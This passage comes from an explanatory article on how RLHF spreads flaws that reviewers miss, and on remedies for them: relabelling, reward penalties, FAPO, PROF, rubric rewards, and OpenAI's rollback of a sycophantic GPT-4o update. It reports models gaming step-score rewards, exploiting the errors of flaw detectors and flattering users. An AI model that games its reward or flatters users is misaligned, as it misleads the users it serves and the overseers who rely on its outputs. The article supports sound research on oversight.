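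Restarting discards anything useful the policy had learned, and the gains faded after three rounds. The models were also small, with 410 million parameters in the policy. A larger reward model stood in for the human labellers, and its judgements counted as correct by definition. Human reviewers who overlook the independence assumption would approve reasoning that relies on it again in each round.

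The effects of a faulty reward can also persist after its removal if the answers it encouraged get into other training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, which also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins. The habit spread to conversations without that personality, and many examples of it were in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to add a corrective instruction to the model's prompt in its coding agent, Codex. This was a quirk of style, but approved answers that contain a false assumption could spread in the same way. A developer who corrects labels should therefore also check whether other training data includes the approved answers.

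### Relabelling the likeliest mistakes

A developer who can't recheck every label can start with the ones most likely to be wrong. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a small set of trusted labels to find them. For each training label, they estimate whether giving it slightly more weight would make the reward model better or worse at predicting the trusted labels. They flag the ones that would make it worse.

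The estimate uses a gradient for each label, which lists how training on that label would change each of the reward model's trainable parameters. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which made the method practical for large datasets. They tested it on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. When they changed some labels to favour long or flattering answers, the method detected the changes better than GPT-4o did. People also checked 100 of the comparisons it flagged in the original data and judged 47 to be mislabelled.

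The choice of trusted labels determines which mistakes the method can find. Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was short and helpful to find a bias towards length, and 171 in which it was objective to find a bias towards flattery. To find the pump error, a developer would need trusted comparisons in which a tidy calculation is rejected because it leaves out a shared cause.

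As in the first audit, the developer also needs to check a random sample of the labels that weren't flagged. Suppose a developer flags 5,000 of 100,000 labels and finds that 47% of them are wrong, then checks a random 400 of the others and finds that 8% are wrong. Correcting the flagged labels fixes 2,350 mistakes, but about 7,600 remain. The flagged labels were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as the others, yet checking them all took more than 800 hours, at ten minutes per label, and correcting them removed only about a quarter of the mistakes.

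Partial relabelling can still be enough. In the earlier break-even example, the flawed answer won 56% of its comparisons with sound ones. Correcting 11% of those wins would bring the two answers level, and correcting 29% would reduce the flawed answer's wins to 40%, which gives it the reward of −0.41 used above. The corrections have to target labels that favour this flaw, because fixing thousands of misclicks would have almost no effect on it. The people who relabel should also be as well equipped as the audit panel, or they will repeat the first reviewers' mistakes.

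### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

If relabelling is too expensive, the developer can keep the labels and correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making a flaw more common. They developed it for agreement with a user's false belief, but the derivation works for any flaw that is either present or absent.

Let $g(x,y)$ again be 1 if an answer has the flaw and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected reward subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from flawed answers:

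$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, g(x,y)$$

As before, the flaw spreads if the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over flawed answers, $m_1$, is larger than the average over all other answers, $m_0$. The penalty shrinks $m_1$ by a factor of $e^{\beta\lambda}$, so the flaw stops spreading when

$$m_1 e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

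If $m_1$ is already smaller than $m_0$, no penalty is necessary.

The penalty is the same for every flawed answer to a prompt, so it changes how likely flawed answers are relative to other answers but not the relative probabilities within each group. This is why Shapira and colleagues can prove that, of all the policies that don't increase the flaw, the one produced by training with the penalty is closest to the policy that uncorrected training would have produced.

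In the earlier three-group example, training at $\beta = 5$ raised the share of answers with hidden flaws from 20% to 57% and reduced the share of sound answers from 50% to 43%. By the formula, a penalty of about 0.33 would hold hidden flaws at 20% and raise sound answers to 80%. A larger penalty would push hidden flaws below 20%.

The exact penalty differs from prompt to prompt, which is impractical for a large training run. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average across all prompts that contain a false belief. They haven't tested either version in training, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

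The difficulty is computing $g$. A model judge or a small classifier can often detect agreement with a user, but to penalise the pump error, the developer needs a detector that recognises when an answer relies on independence that the prompt rules out. The original reviewers approved the flaw because they couldn't do this reliably. With such a detector, the developer could have checked the labels in the first place.

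Training can make the flaws that an imperfect detector misses more common. Suppose the detector always recognises 60% of the answers with hidden flaws and always misses the other 40%. In the three-group example, the missed ones start at 8% of all answers. Even if the penalty eliminated every flaw that the detector recognised, the missed ones would grow to 35% at $\beta = 5$. That is well above the original 20% for all hidden flaws, and the detector would report none. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector is noisy and that optimising against it may exploit its errors.

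### Penalising bad reasoning behind right answers

Researchers have built and tested detectors of this kind for maths problems, where training usually rewards any solution that ends in the right answer. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning in solutions with correct answers from three models. It found flaws such as guesses and skipped steps in 20–40% of these solutions. When they trained one of the models further, it solved more problems, but the share of its correct answers that had flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

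Their method, flawed-aware policy optimisation (FAPO), gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1, and a right answer with flawed reasoning $1-\lambda$. With the default $\lambda = 1$, the flawed solution gets 0. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average for several attempts at the same problem, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. The same reward of 0 can therefore encourage a flawed solution early in training and discourage it later, as in these invented groups of eight attempts:

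| Stage | Sound | Right answer, flawed reasoning | Wrong answer | Average reward | Effect on flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 2 | 5 | −0.5 | More likely |
| Late | 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | Less likely |

The switch happens when the ratio of sound to wrong solutions passes $2/\lambda - 1$, so a larger penalty $\lambda$ takes effect sooner. With $\lambda = 1$, it happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones.

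Ding and colleagues designed the penalty this way because they believe flawed solutions are "stepping stones" that help a weak model learn to reach right answers. They report that treating flawed solutions as wrong from the start slowed early progress, though the model still ended up better than one trained without a penalty. In their comparison of settings, though, the 7-billion-parameter model did better the sooner training began penalizing flawed solutions. It scored 32.1 with no penalty, 34.6 when the switch came late, 36.8 with the default and 39.6 when it came early.

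With a 32-billion-parameter model, FAPO raised accuracy on two sets of competition problems by 3.5 and 4 percentage points. According to the automatic judge, the share of correct solutions that were flawed fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on one set and from 10.9% to 1.7% on the other, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on multiple-choice science questions. People checked 60 correct solutions from each model and found flaws in 15 from the model trained without FAPO and 9 from the model trained with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

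Ding and colleagues trained a small detector to replace Qwen3-32B, so the method added less than 20% to training time. On their test, the detector found 91% of flawed solutions, and 87.5% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. But its training labels came from Qwen3-32B, not from human reviewers, and it is given the correct final answer while it checks the reasoning. The 20–40% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many human-approved answers are flawed. The tidy pump answer would fail a check against an answer key. RLHF often has no key, and the detector would have to find flaws that the reviewers missed.

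### Filtering instead of scoring

*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the detector's score to select training data and keeps it out of the reward. Its method, PROF, generates more solutions than training needs, and a separate model scores each step. Among the solutions with the right answer, PROF keeps those with the best average step scores. It then trains on these and a similar number of wrong solutions, using only the correctness of the final answer as the reward.

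They chose filtering because adding the step scores to the reward taught the policy to write long, repetitive steps that scored well. Its average accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for training on final answers alone and 51.7% for PROF. Ding and colleagues saw a similar problem when they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, and their policy left out any uncertain step. For the pump question, a reward like this could teach a model to leave the independence assumption unstated.

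The filter is fairly weak. In a test on 2,000 solutions, Claude judged 26% of the correct ones to have flawed reasoning. PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions, which removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed. PROF also needs more computation than ordinary training because it discards many of the solutions it generates, but it still performed better when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same amount.

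After training, 8% of correct solutions had flawed reasoning without PROF and 6% with it. Ding and colleagues trained the same base model but found a steady 30%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The two teams used different judges and problems, so neither team's results can be taken as the normal rate.

Neither team reports results for assumptions separately, but *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a small reward model used it to score whole solutions from 0 to 10. The paper compares a policy trained on these scores with one trained on final answers, counting how many solutions with correct answers contain each kind of flaw.

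| Flaw in a correct solution | Trained on final answers | Trained on marking schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to the right answer without deriving it | 175 | 50 |
| Uses an operation without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Makes an unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Multiplying probabilities without checking independence could count as either of the middle two. Unverified assumptions fell by only 22%, while unexplained jumps fell by 71%. Gemini also did the counting, although it agreed well with human experts in a separate check. Mang and colleagues' reward model was a much weaker detector, scoring 0.69 on a measure where 1 means finding every flawed solution with no false alarms.

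### Remedies that gave up quality

*Alignment Tampering* shows what can happen when a developer tries to remove an unwanted trait without a detector for it. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns in the labels. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can influence its score, WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and RRM adds artificial comparisons to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The starting policy used the word "AI" in 19% of its answers. The results after PPO training were as follows.

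| Reward model | Highest share of answers with "AI" | Best win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100% | Above 90% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% |

A win rate of 50% means no improvement, so the two methods that limited use of the word also lost much of the benefit of training. None of the three methods helped with best-of-N.

Hahm and colleagues also repeated the process for five rounds, pooling the labels and restarting from the initial policy each time, as Wolf and colleagues recommend. The word spread as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then the best policies used it in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had it in both answers and gave no reason to favour it. But answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

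These remedies had to trade one for the other because the better answers in the data usually contained the word. A more direct approach is to add comparisons in which the better answer lacks the unwanted trait. For the pumps, each comparison would pair a clear, well-written answer that accounts for the shared supply with a tidy answer that doesn't. Someone has to identify the trait before writing those pairs, and Hahm and colleagues' detection method, which looks for two distinct clusters of answers with different rewards, had a false positive rate of 56%.

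### Withdrawing a released model

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the model overly supportive and insincere. It gave a fuller account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

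The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The updated model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

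OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results look good.

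User approval was part of both the reward and the final test, so a good test result couldn't rule out that the model had simply become better at winning approval. The testers' judgement was more independent, but OpenAI had no rule for how much weight to give it.

The case concerned flattery more than flawed reasoning. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and people noticed within days. Someone who gets the tidy pump answer has no reason to complain until both pumps fail. To catch that kind of error after release, a developer would need experts to check a random sample of real answers regularly, and would need to decide beforehand what level of error would lead it to withdraw the model. It would also have to audit the version it plans to restore, because that version may make the same mistake, though less often, if the same reviewers labelled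 its training data.
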